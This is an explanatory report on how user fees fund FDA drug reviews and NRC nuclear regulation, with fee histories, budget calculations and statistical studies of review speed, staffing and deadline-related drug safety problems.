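The 2002 renewal extended fee funding to the laboratory and animal studies that precede human trials and, for the first time, to general safety monitoring after approval. The monitoring money covered only drugs approved after October 1, 2002, and only their first three years on the market. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* reported at the time that the new money would double the number of post-approval reviewers to 200.

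When Congress renewed the fees in 2007, it removed the three-year limit. It also let the FDA use fees to build better systems for detecting side effects and to enforce new requirements for label changes, risk plans and studies after approval. The renewal set aside $225 million over five years for safety work after approval, about 8 percent of the fees the FDA collected in that period. The 2012 renewal kept the wider list of permitted uses but no longer set aside a specific sum.

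The FDA still cannot use these fees for reviewing the advertising of drugs already on sale, for most enforcement after approval, or for factory inspections unrelated to an application or to the safety requirements added in 2007. It must fund this work from appropriations, and much of the work involves checking on companies that already have the approval they wanted. The fees also don't cover generic drugs, which have their own fee program.

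### From supplement to main source

Fees have gone from a small addition to the main source of money for reviewing new drugs.

| Fiscal year | Fees collected | Staff paid from fees | Fee share of drug review spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $36 million | — | — |
| 1997 | $88 million | about 600 (1996) | 36% |
| 2002 | $143 million | about 1,060 | 47% |
| 2012 | $702 million (budgeted) | more than 2,000 | 62% (2010) |
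| 2025 | $1,458 million | about 4,100 | 77% |

In 1993, the program's first year, the FDA spent only $8.9 million of the fees it collected. The staff figure for 1996 is the National Academies' count of posts in new drug review. The 2002 figure is the number of staff-years added to drug review since 1992, all paid for by fees. The 2025 figure is an estimate that assumes fees paid for 80 percent of the program's 5,153 staff-years because they covered 80 percent of its payroll costs. The 62 percent share comes from FDA testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation.

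These shares cover only the review of drugs that fall under PDUFA, including some safety work after approval. Other published figures are shares of the FDA's whole human drugs program, which also includes work such as generic drug review. On that basis, the Congressional Research Service put PDUFA's share at 52 percent in 2012.

The staff figures are good evidence that the fees increased the FDA's capacity to review drugs. The agency devoted 1,277 staff-years to this work in 1992 and four times as many in 2025. Congress might have paid for some of the increase without the fees, but it had declined to do so while the backlog built up. The same figures show how much review capacity the FDA would lose if the fees stopped.

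### Expiry every five years

The fees will stop on September 30, 2027, unless Congress renews the law. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to the *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, noted that talks on the terms for 2028 through 2032 were under way by mid-2026.

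Congress has renewed the law every time, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA, industry groups and most members of Congress regard each renewal as must-pass legislation. But the 2022 renewal came late. The president signed it on September 30, the last day of the old program, so the FDA had to draw on its reserves and plead with companies to pay their program fees as soon as possible. It had collected most of the fees by November 10, according to *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*, a report in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication.

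## How fee recovery works at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress imposed the NRC's fees largely to reduce the federal deficit, whereas the drug fees began as a bargain with industry. The NRC's duty to collect fees has no expiry date. The law requires the agency to recover a set share of its budget, so the fees pay for inspections, research and rule-writing as well as reviews.

### How the share grew

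The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets federal agencies charge an identifiable recipient for a specific benefit, such as the review of a license application. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published its first fee schedule under that law in 1968. *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, 2021) calculates that a large reactor then owed about $314,000 in 2020 dollars. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that campaigns for new reactor designs, published the report. The commission also tried to charge companies for holding a license, but had to refund the money because the 1952 law covered only specific benefits.

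Congress removed that obstacle in 1986, when it told the NRC to recover up to a third of its budget. A federal appeals court ruled that the new law did not require the agency to identify a specific benefit for each payer, and the NRC has charged annual fees ever since.

| Fiscal years | What the NRC had to recover |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | No fixed share; fees covered about 20% of licensing costs |
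| From 1987 | Up to 33% of the budget |
| 1988–1990 | About 45% |
| 1991–2000 | About 100%, less money from a separate nuclear waste fund |
| 2001–2005 | Two points less each year, reaching 90% |
| 2006–2020 | About 90% |
| Since 2021 | About 100%, less the cost of excluded activities |

The budget law of 1990 made the largest change, requiring the NRC to collect about $465 million for 1991 instead of the $157 million it would have collected under the old one-third rule. The NRC's *Revision of Fee Schedules; 100% Fee Recovery* (1991) gives deficit reduction as a primary purpose of the law. The leaders of the Senate committee that oversaw the agency had opposed full recovery as "impractical and inequitable," partly because companies under other regulators had no such burden.

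Congress later lowered the share of the budget that fees must recover to 90 percent because, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) explained, license holders had been paying for work that did not directly benefit them, such as the agency's international programs. The current rule, set by the *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* of 2019, restored the share to 100 percent but first subtracts a list of excluded activities, so the share of the total budget recovered through fees did not rise. Nuclear Regulatory Commission figures for 2012 show $909.5 million to recover from a budget of $1,038.1 million, or 88 percent. The share for 2026 is 84 percent.

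### Congress sets the budget first

Each year the NRC asks Congress for a budget, and Congress decides how much the agency may spend. The NRC then writes a rule that sets fees to match. The fees go to the Treasury and offset the appropriation. For fiscal year 2026, the president signed the appropriation on January 23, and the fee rule took effect on August 17, ten and a half months into the year.

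A company therefore cannot shrink the NRC's budget by refusing to pay. It would still owe the debt, and the agency would spread the shortfall over other fee payers. For 2026 the NRC added $4.5 million to the annual fees to cover invoices it expected to go unpaid, and subtracted $4.6 million for late payments from earlier years. The FDA is more exposed to late payment because it spends the fees it collects.

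The NRC cannot increase its budget by charging higher fees. Its fines do not count toward the recovery target. The lawmakers who finalized the 1990 law endorsed excluding fines, reasoning that a fine would lose its purpose if it reduced the offender's annual fee.

These rules prevent two of the ways fees might bias a regulator, since the NRC faces no renewal deadline and no single payer can deprive it of funds. But they give the nuclear industry a reason to want a smaller regulator, because licensees repay most of any budget increase that Congress grants. Reactor owners mostly pay for general oversight, whereas a drug company that pays more can hope for quicker decisions on its own products. Several comments on the 2026 fee rule complained about the overall size of the NRC's budget.

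### The bill for 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 fee rule starts from the budget and works down to the fees.

| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Budget from Congress | 971.5 |
| Less excluded activities | −152.6 |
| Less net adjustment for late payments | −0.1 |
| Amount to recover | 818.8 |
| of which service fees | 188.2 |
| of which annual fees | 630.6 |

Taxpayers cover the excluded activities, which total $152.6 million. Half of that is "fee relief," a category the NRC itself defines for costs it thinks paying licensees should not bear. Fee relief includes $13.7 million for universities and other nonprofit schools that owe no fees, $10.4 million for discounts to small businesses, and $14.2 million for helping states that regulate radioactive materials themselves. The largest exclusions outside fee relief are $20.6 million for work on nuclear exports and international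 cooperation, $19.4 million for a discount to developers of advanced reactors, $19.2 million for preparing to regulate those reactors, and $14.4 million for homeland security.

The NRC estimates how much it will collect in service fees that year, then uses annual fees to raise the rest of what it must recover. It divides the annual fees among classes of licensee according to how much work each class creates for the agency. Operating power reactors owe $527.6 million, or 84 percent of all annual fees. About 2,200 users of radioactive materials, including medical users and industrial radiographers, together owe $47.3 million.

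### What an hour of review costs

The NRC bills most service fees by the hour. It adds up three costs and divides them by the hours that its front-line staff will spend on regulatory work:

hourly rate = ($361.3 million + $115.3 million + $312.3 million) / (1,582.1 × 1,481 hours) = $337

The hourly rate covers the pay and benefits of front-line staff, the support they get within their programs, and agency-wide overhead, including computers, rent and the inspector general. The NRC budgeted for the equivalent of 1,582.1 full-time front-line staff, each with 1,481 productive hours a year after leave, training and general administration. Pay and benefits account for about $154 of the hourly rate, so more than half of the rate covers support and overhead. The NRC charges separately for outside contractors.

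The NRC's hourly rate was $288 in 2021, according to *Bill eyes eliminating NRC fees for advancing fission and fusion license*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells. The rate was $318 in 2025 and rose again in 2026, mainly because the NRC expected to have 121 fewer front-line staff, most of whom had resigned under a federal program that encouraged departures. Agency-wide overhead fell by only half a percent, so each remaining staff hour had to cover more of it.

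The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, removed support and overhead from the rate for developers of advanced reactors. Since October 2025 they have paid only for the pay and benefits of front-line reactor staff:

reduced rate = $282.8 million / 1,831,405 hours = $154

A review that takes 10,000 hours costs $3.37 million at the full rate and $1.54 million at the reduced rate. Taxpayers cover the $1.83 million difference, because the law excludes the uncharged overhead from the amount that other licensees must repay. The $19.4 million set aside for this in 2026 would cover the discount on roughly 106,000 hours, or a year's work for about 70 people.

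A reactor qualifies for the discount if it offers significant improvements, such as better built-in safety features or cheaper power, over the commercial reactors under construction in January 2019. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says on its page *NRC Fees* that it will apply this definition broadly. Until September 30, 2030, companies that have not yet applied can also get the lower rate for work described in a plan they file with the agency.

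### Limits on what companies pay

The 2019 law limits the annual fee for a reactor to its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. For 2026 the ceiling is $6.537 million, and the actual fee is $5.554 million. Owners also pay $325,000 per reactor toward the oversight of spent fuel and closed plants. The NRC can waive the ceiling for a year by telling Congress in writing that the ceiling may compromise its safety and security mission.

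Under a second limit, corporate support costs, such as finance, personnel and information technology, should not exceed 30 percent of the budget the NRC requests. This limit does not apply to what the agency finally spends. Both limits apply only "to the maximum extent practicable."

Applicants can't tell from either limit what a review will cost. The NRC could give an estimate, but the applicant owed the full cost even if the estimate was far too low. The 2025 executive order called for fixed caps on service fees, which have limited that risk since October 1, 2026. The NRC sets a maximum for each kind of review and a lower, tailored cap for applications that look simpler.

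| Review | Cap at the full rate | Cap for advanced reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a new design | $33.6 million | $17.0 million |
| Combined license to build and operate, no prior approvals | $30.1 million | $14.6 million |
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million |
| Renewing a reactor's license | $5.4 million | — |

The cap covers the period from the NRC's acceptance of a complete application to its final decision. It does not cover discussions before the application. The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure," meaning a problem that a diligent applicant could reasonably have avoided, that the agency did not cause, and that will lead to substantial delay or much more work.

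If a review runs over for any other reason, the NRC promises to finish it without charging the excess to the applicant or to other licensees. If a review at the full rate ran 10,000 hours over its cap, the NRC would forgo $3.37 million. The rule refers to the agency's power to exclude fee-relief activities from recovery but does not identify who will pay. Since neither the applicant nor other licensees can be charged, the cost must fall on taxpayers. Other work at the NRC may suffer too, because the extra hours come out of a budget that Congress has already fixed.

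Such overruns could be large. Gilbert and colleagues put the fees for certifying the design of NuScale, a small modular reactor, at about $70 million, more than twice the present cap for a new design. The NRC based its caps on past reviews, adjusted for inflation, but removed outliers and assumed new procedures would save time. If those savings did not appear, a review as difficult as NuScale's would far exceed the cap.

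The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that has pressed for faster reactor licensing, opposed the caps even though they would lower applicants' bills. Its *NRC Fee Reform Should Improve Performance, Not Impose Rigid Caps* argues that costs depend on things nobody can price in advance, such as technical problems found during the review. Other commenters feared that staff would avoid work likely to exceed a cap, or that applicants would delay. The NRC replied that the caps would instead push staff to find the most important safety issues early.

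The caps are only about two months old, so both sides are predicting their effects. But the critics have identified a real change in incentives. Under hourly billing, the NRC can charge for the time its staff spend on an additional safety question. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC can't charge for that time, and the extra work counts as an overrun on a manager's record. The NRC's budget for the year doesn't change, so any pressure to drop the question would come from the manager's record rather than from a loss of money.

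### What happens when a reactor closes

The NRC divides the reactors' $527.6 million share equally among them, so each reactor's annual fee depends on how many are operating. That number rose from 94 in the 2025 rule to 95 in the 2026 rule because the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status after a shutdown.

| Reactors sharing the cost | Annual fee per reactor |
|---|---|
| 97 | $5.44 million |
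| 95 (actual) | $5.55 million |
| 94 | $5.61 million |
| 85 | $6.21 million |
| 80 | $6.60 million |

The return of Palisades lowered the fee for each of the other reactors by about $59,000. Two more closed plants, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa, may also restart. Ten closures would add about $650,000 to the fee for each remaining reactor, and fifteen would push the fee above the 2019 ceiling. The NRC would then have to waive the ceiling, find the money elsewhere or spend less. These figures are based on a constant reactor budget, but a closure would also reduce the agency's inspection work somewhat.

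Gilbert and colleagues report that the NRC's budget fell by more than 30 percent and its staff by 25 percent between the mid-2010s and 2021, as plants retired and applications declined. One purpose of the 2019 law is to avoid burdening existing licensees unfairly for "premature existing reactor closures." A long decline in the industry is a greater risk to the NRC than one owner's departure, because it leaves fewer companies to share the cost and gives each a stronger reason to demand savings.

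One company can run many reactors and so pay a large share of the fees. Each reactor accounts for about 1.1 percent of the class's annual fees. A company with 20 of the 95 reactors would pay 21 percent, or $111 million, which is nearly 14 percent of the total the NRC must recover. A drug company with 100 products pays under 3 percent of the drug fees, and a far smaller share of the FDA's budget. But the nuclear operator cannot move its reactors to another regulator, and if it closed them, its competitors would by law have to pay most of its share.

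### Does hourly billing reward slow reviews?

Under a fixed budget, a longer review changes who pays the NRC's fees but not the total. If the NRC plans to bill one applicant for 10,000 more hours, it expects $3.37 million more in service fees and lowers total annual fees by the same amount, which saves existing owners up to about $35,000 per reactor. In the 2025 executive order, the president nonetheless accused the NRC of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees" (Federal Register, 2025).

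The 2026 rule shows the same mechanism in reverse. The NRC expected $15.5 million less in service fees from the reactor class because it had cut the hours it needed to renew reactor licenses and had finished a large NuScale review. That alone added about $163,000 to each reactor's annual fee. Faster reviews thus raised the annual bill for owners who had no application pending, and the agency had gained nothing by billing the extra hours before.

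A more plausible motive for slow work is to justify next year's budget, since staff can lose their jobs when work disappears, as the cuts after the mid-2010s showed. That motive would also exist under tax funding, but hourly billing may weaken resistance to slow work because the applicant pays for the delay. None of this proves that reviewers prolonged their work.

The history of reactor building does not prove it either. The executive order contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 with the few it has authorized since. But the decline began when fees covered only about a fifth of licensing costs, more than a decade before full cost recovery. Gilbert and colleagues, who favor lower fees, note that by April 2021 no reactor licensed since the 1990 law had started operating, but attribute the lack of construction to broader economic concerns.

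Recent cases show that hourly billing does not by itself prevent the NRC from completing reviews quickly. The agency planned 27 months to review the construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming and took 18, according to its own figures. It also renewed the license of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in less than 12 months, according to *Nuclear EOs* (2026), an article from the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. Congress and the White House were pressing hard for speed by then, so these cases cannot show how the agency would behave without that pressure.

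Hourly billing may do more harm by discouraging companies from talking to the regulator. The NRC offers a free introductory meeting but must start charging once the discussion turns technical. In a 1990 NRC survey of nuclear operators, one respondent said the fees discouraged companies from submitting technical reports that could have improved efficiency or safety. A company that avoids asking questions to save on fees may discover a design problem later, when it is harder to fix.

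### Paying to prepare for new designs

Reactor developers also complain that fee recovery left the NRC unprepared for their designs. The NRC has to train reviewers and write suitable rules before the first application for a new kind of reactor arrives, when it has no applicant to bill. It could add the cost to annual fees, but then the owners of existing reactors would pay to prepare for designs that might compete with theirs. Stephen Burns, a former NRC commissioner, wrote in 2017 that these owners "may not all be supportive" of such spending. Their reluctance could hold back newcomers in much the way Stigler feared, even though Congress designed the fees for a different purpose.

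The 90 percent rule made it hard for Congress to solve the problem with public money. According to a Senate report, an extra $1 million from taxpayers required another $9 million in fees to keep the fee share at 90 percent. Congress began to exclude the cost of preparing for advanced reactors from the calculation, starting with about $5 million in 2018, and the 2019 law kept the exclusion. The excluded amount reached $23.8 million in 2025 and fell to $19.2 million in 2026.

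Gilbert and colleagues think this is too little. The first company to apply with a new design pays for much of what the NRC needs to learn about it, and later applicants benefit from that work for free. The fees are a small part of a reactor's lifetime cost, but they fall due years before the plant earns anything, which is especially hard on a start-up. They recommend that Congress greatly reduce or abolish fees for new license applications, arguing that safety review and low-carbon power benefit the public as well as the applicant. They cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not charge manufacturers for reviewing aircraft designs.

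The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also backed a bill to end review fees for advanced reactors. The ADVANCE Act instead cut the hourly rate by more than half, so applicants still pay for the reviewers' own time. Funding for the NRC's preparation work is less secure because the exclusion that supports it ends on January 1, 2031. Unless Congress extends it, existing licensees will again have to pay for the NRC to prepare for their future competitors.

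## Statistical studies of review speed and staffing

Congress changed the NRC's fee-recovery rate repeatedly, but drug fees began with a single law in 1992, so researchers can compare the FDA's approval times before and after it. Approval times were already falling before 1992, so for a fair comparison researchers need to estimate how far they would have fallen without the fees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce attributes the whole fall to the fees.

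### How much of the fall came from the fees

*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) used FDA records of 662 new drugs submitted between late 1979 and 2002 and eventually approved. The average time from submission to approval was 33.6 months in 1979–1986 and 28.2 months in 1987–1992. It then dropped to 18.6 months under the first fee law (1992–1997) and 16.1 months under the second (1997–2002).

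The four researchers described each drug's approval time with an equation of this form:

ln(months to approval) = constant + a × T + b × F₁ + c × F₂ + other factors

T counts the years since 1979. F₁ counts the years since 1992 for drugs submitted under the first fee law and is zero for all other drugs. F₂ does the same for drugs submitted under the second. The other factors include the type of disease and whether the FDA gave the drug priority. The estimates were a = −0.017, b = −0.081 and c = −0.037. Because the equation uses logarithms, these are roughly percentage changes per year. Approval times were falling by about 1.7 percent a year regardless of the fees, and by nearly another 8 percent a year under the first law.

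Setting b and c to zero gives an estimate of what would have happened without the fee laws.

| Predicted months to approval | 1991 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fee laws | 24.2 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Without them | 24.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |

On these figures, the fee laws account for 6.2 months of a 10-month fall, or 62 percent. Their estimated effect was larger in 1997, at 7.4 months, so the whole gain came in the first five years. Berndt and colleagues suggest that the FDA made the easiest improvements first.

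The 62 percent estimate depends heavily on the trend in approval times before the fees, which is uncertain. The paper's margin of error for that trend ranges from almost no decline to a decline of about 3.3 percent a year. At the faster rate, approval times would have reached about 17 months by 2002 without any fees, and the fee laws would account for only a third of the fall. The researchers also adjusted for periods when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner. In three of the four versions of this analysis, the earlier trend vanished and the fee laws seemed to matter more, but the researchers called these results fragile.

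The study also leaves out rejected and withdrawn applications, because the FDA would not release data on them, so it can't show whether the fees changed which drugs won approval. The FDA supplied the data, and the economist Tomas Philipson, who wrote the study with three others, was on leave at the agency as an adviser to its commissioner.

The FDA's deadlines require only that it answer an application, and approvals lagged well behind them. The first fee law came with a goal of answering 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, yet only 14 percent of the standard drugs in the study won approval that quickly. GAO found in 2002 that more applications were going through several rounds of review. Among standard applications that won approval, the share approved in the first round fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001. Over roughly the same period, the median approval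 time for standard drugs with new molecules rose from 13 months to 20. A reviewer who found a problem late could meet the deadline by sending the company a list of unresolved issues, which started another round.

### More staff or stronger incentives?

The fee laws brought money, staff and deadlines at once, and Berndt and colleagues measured the combined effect of all three. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tried to isolate the effect of staffing. Using 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, they found that review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from companies or from Congress.

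That estimate roughly matches what happened. Staff at the FDA's drugs center rose from 1,408 in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000, according to an article by Mary Olson, then at Yale, for the Cato Institute. At 3.3 months per 100 people, the extra 372 would have shortened reviews by about 12 months. The average approval time in Berndt and colleagues' data fell by almost exactly that much between 1987–1992 and 1997–2002.

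But the rate can't hold indefinitely, since another 500 people would have brought the average review time close to zero. The FDA now devotes about 5,000 staff-years to drug review, so adding or losing 100 people probably has a much smaller effect than it did in the 1990s. *Hire Don’t Fire at the FDA* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 3.3-month figure to argue against staff cuts. Having fewer reviewers plausibly slows reviews, but the old figure is a poor guide to how much.

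Olson doubts that staffing explains most of the drop in review times. Before 1992, years with more staff tended to have longer reviews, and several budget increases did little to shorten them. Olson compared average review times for each year from 1971 to 1998 and found that reviews were 34 to 35 percent shorter under the fee law, even after adjusting for the number of applications and either the FDA's budget or its staff. Olson argues that the drugs center sped up because it received most of the fee money and would lose it if Congress judged its performance poor and let the program lapse.

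This evidence also has weaknesses. Olson had only 28 yearly averages, few of them from after 1992, and the estimated effect of the fee law includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The earlier link between more staff and slower reviews may also exist because slow reviews gave Congress more reason to pay for reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues had far more data, but applications under review in the same year largely shared the same staffing. Both studies had to separate the effects of more staff from those of new deadlines, which were introduced at almost the same time.

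The FDA favors the staffing explanation. It spent almost 70 percent of its 2002 fee money on pay and benefits and called the added staff the most critical factor in meeting its goals, though an agency asking for money has a strong incentive to say so. Manhattan Institute's *An FDA Report Card*, a think-tank study of nearly 200 products launched from 2004 to 2012, found large differences among the FDA's 12 review divisions. The cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as the average and three times as fast as the slowest divisions, without greater resources. Patients with cancer or HIV often have effective advocates and few other treatments, so Carpenter's theory of approval would predict faster decisions in those divisions whatever their staffing.

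Staff and incentives probably both mattered, but how much each contributed affects the case for fees. If staff accounted for most of the increase in speed, Congress could have had faster reviews by paying for the same people from taxes. If much of the increase came from the threat of losing the fees, tax funding might not have worked as well, but the speed then came partly from the financial dependence that worries critics. Olson accepts this and writes that the features that made the program effective also create the potential for a conflict of interest.

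### What happened to the rest of the FDA

GAO's 2002 report supports the claim that fees increased the FDA's capacity to review drugs, but the agency as a whole had slightly fewer staff in 2000 than before the fees began.

| | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-years on drug and biologic review | 1,277 | 2,346 |
| Staff-years on all other work | 7,736 | 6,571 |
| Total staff-years | 9,013 | 8,917 |
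| Spending on drug and biologic review | $120 million | $315 million |
| Spending on all other work | $606 million | $782 million |

The other work included food safety, medical devices and generic drugs. Inspections of device makers declined, and the FDA did not routinely inspect those that made lower-risk devices.

The spending trigger is part of the explanation. The FDA couldn't know exactly how much public money it had spent on drug review until the year was over, so it spent more than the required minimum as a precaution. The excess was between 3 and 10 percent in most years, but it reached 23 percent in 1996 and 18 percent in 1997, when managers were especially keen to meet their goals. Over nine years the excess totaled about $107 million.

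The renewal passed in 1997 made the FDA's actual spending that year the new minimum. In a temporary effort to meet the deadlines, the agency had spent $22 million more than the old rule required. From then on, it had to keep spending at that higher level, adjusted upward for inflation, using public money that it might have used elsewhere.

Pay raises took even more money from other programs. Between 1994 and 2001, the FDA had to cover about $250 million in mandatory raises that Congress had not funded, and Congress had reserved most of its budget increases for particular programs. The trigger pushed more of this cost onto the other programs, although the drug fees didn't cause the shortage.

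Some of the new capacity went into services for drug companies. Under the 1997 renewal, the FDA accepted goals for meeting with companies while they were still developing their drugs, and it scheduled 1,361 such meetings in 2001. Reviewers estimated that a meeting involving every scientific specialty took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, and they told the consulting firm KPMG that the meeting goals were a burden. The meetings also have public value, because early advice can spare patients a badly designed trial.

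The FDA also had trouble keeping its reviewers. From 1998 to 2000 it lost an average of 14.1 percent of its mathematical statisticians each year, compared with 3.9 percent at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and 3.7 percent at the National Institutes of Health. The rate among medical officers was 10.5 percent, about twice that at either of the other agencies. GAO thought the workload under the fee program might have contributed. FDA officials also blamed higher salaries in the drug industry, which wanted people with drug review experience. GAO had no comparable figures from before the fees, so its comparison can't show that the fees made turnover worse.

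FDA officials told GAO that reviewers were giving up training to meet the deadlines. The agency recommended about 20 days of training and professional development a year. In 2000 and 2001, reviewers of biologic products, such as vaccines, averaged 12 days, while those in the much larger drug center averaged 19.

### Did bigger payers get faster reviews?

Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, looked for favoritism toward companies that pay more by comparing drugs that the FDA approved just before and just after the fees began. From 1990 to 1992, larger companies, more experienced ones and those that spent heavily on research got faster reviews. From 1993 to 1995, these advantages disappeared. Only foreign companies still had an advantage, and it was smaller than before. Olson concluded that the fees had made the FDA treat companies more equally.

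Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals*, tested whether large companies got faster approvals because of political influence. They collected companies' lobbying budgets and studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA had not approved. Large companies did get faster approvals, but lobbying and other signs of influence did not consistently explain why. The FDA's familiarity with a company accounted for 30 to 55 percent of the advantage. Familiarity and the faster approval of the first drugs for a disease together accounted for as much as 70 percent.

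Including unapproved drugs made the large companies' advantage look bigger, so Olson's sample of approved drugs may have understated it. The newer study had information on the companies for only 538 drugs, and this information was scarcer for unapproved drugs, partly because the FDA may not acknowledge that an application is pending.

*Regulating the Regulators* (Peña Brown, 2020), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, compared the total fees each company paid with the average time the FDA took to approve its drugs, allowing for other differences between companies. It found little if any association. This is mildly reassuring, because companies that submit many drugs pay more and also become more familiar to the FDA, so their reviews might have been faster even without favoritism.

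But this design can't detect favor toward the whole industry. If the FDA became less demanding and every company's review got three months shorter, the difference in review times between large and small payers would stay the same, and the thesis would show no effect. Since the FDA pools its fees, any bias is more likely to come from the industry's collective influence, which none of these comparisons between companies can measure. The comparisons also measure only speed, so they could miss a weak drug that the FDA approved after a review of normal length.

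### Weighing faster access against harm

Faster approval can save lives if the drugs work, but patients may die if reviewers miss dangers. Berndt and colleagues write that a full accounting would include the benefit to patients of getting drugs earlier, as well as the expense of extra reviewers, any distortion of companies' research spending and any decline in the quality of the drugs that the FDA approves.

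One way to compare gains and losses is to count years of life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 new drugs each save 4,000 life-years for every year they are on sale, and that the fees bring each one to market six months sooner. The gain is

30 × 4,000 × 0.5 = 60,000 life-years.

Suppose also that one of the drugs turns out to be dangerous, and patients lose 10,000 life-years before its maker withdraws it. Even if a slower review would certainly have caught the danger, the fees seem to have saved far more life-years than were lost.

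The gain depends on how much better the new drugs are than the treatments patients already had. In Berndt and colleagues' sample, only 30 percent of drugs had the priority status that marks an expected advance. If 9 of the 30 drugs in the example brought any improvement, the gain would fall to 18,000 life-years. The calculation also assumes that without fees, the FDA would not have had the extra money. If Congress had paid for the same reviewers with tax revenue, patients might have had much of the gain anyway.

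However, withdrawals are an incomplete measure of harm. If hurried reviews had also missed a lesser danger in each of the other 29 drugs, each causing the loss of 2,000 life-years, the additional loss would be 58,000 life-years. Together with the 10,000 lost to the withdrawn drug, this would outweigh the original gain. Yet all 29 drugs might stay on sale, perhaps with a stronger warning on the label. Wolfe (2014), of the consumer group Public Citizen, therefore counts new safety warnings as well as withdrawals.

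Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, found no statistically significant difference between the shares of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the fees began. Marginal Revolution cites this result, along with a later analysis by Philipson and colleagues, as evidence that faster approval reduced safety little or not at all. But GAO counted only 6 withdrawals among the 193 new-molecule drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 (3.1 percent) and 9 among the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.5 percent). These counts are too small to rule out a doubling of the underlying risk.

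A drug's withdrawal does not always point to a hasty review. The diet drug Redux spent 35 months at the FDA before its approval in 1996, and its maker withdrew it a year later because it could damage heart valves. The decision to withdraw a drug also depends on what else patients can take. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on the market despite documented deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer medicines with similar benefits.

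## Statistical studies of deadlines and drug safety

Some researchers have studied decisions made in the last weeks before a deadline, because withdrawal rates before and after 1992 are too crude a measure to show whether hurry made drug review worse. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that got more time and scrutiny, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA officials disputed the finding in the same journal that year. Carpenter then studied the question again with three new coauthors and a longer series of drugs.

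### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first studied the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs with new molecules that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still pending, adjusting for staff numbers at the drugs center and for which large company had applied. The table gives approval rates relative to a baseline of 1.

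| Drugs | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, before the fee law (months 4, 6, 8) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Priority, 6-month deadline | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, before the fee law (months 10, 12, 14) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Standard, 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10-month deadline | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Approvals surged in the sixth and twelfth months of review only after the fee law. When the FDA shortened the standard deadline from 12 months to 10, the twelfth-month surge moved to the tenth month. It's hard to think of an explanation other than the deadline.

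The drop after the deadline is less clear. The rate for priority drugs was still 11.1 in the seventh month, and under the 10-month deadline the fall from the tenth month to the eleventh or twelfth was small enough to be due to chance. Some decline makes sense, though, because managers have less reason to hurry a drug that is already late and can no longer count toward the year's goal.

### Safety problems after approval

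Bunching would do no harm if reviewers were only finishing work they would otherwise have put off. Carpenter and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to 337 new-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007. They compared near-deadline approvals, meaning those in the deadline month or the month before, with approvals at any other time. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of drugs already available for the disease and the company's past approvals.

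The results for most outcomes are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the article.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Range |
|---|---|---|
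| New boxed warning | odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

A boxed (or "black-box") warning is the most serious warning that the FDA requires on a label. The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. The withdrawal estimate is large but very imprecise. If companies withdrew 2 percent of the comparison drugs, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean they withdrew about 12 percent of the near-deadline drugs, but the range allows anything from 3 to 39 percent.

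Lateness in a review could matter because the FDA usually settles a drug's label, including its warnings and instructions, near the end. The agency also consults outside advisory committees about difficult applications and labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs were less likely to go before a committee once the deadlines existed. Near-deadline drugs also seemed to get fewer committee reviews than other drugs, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

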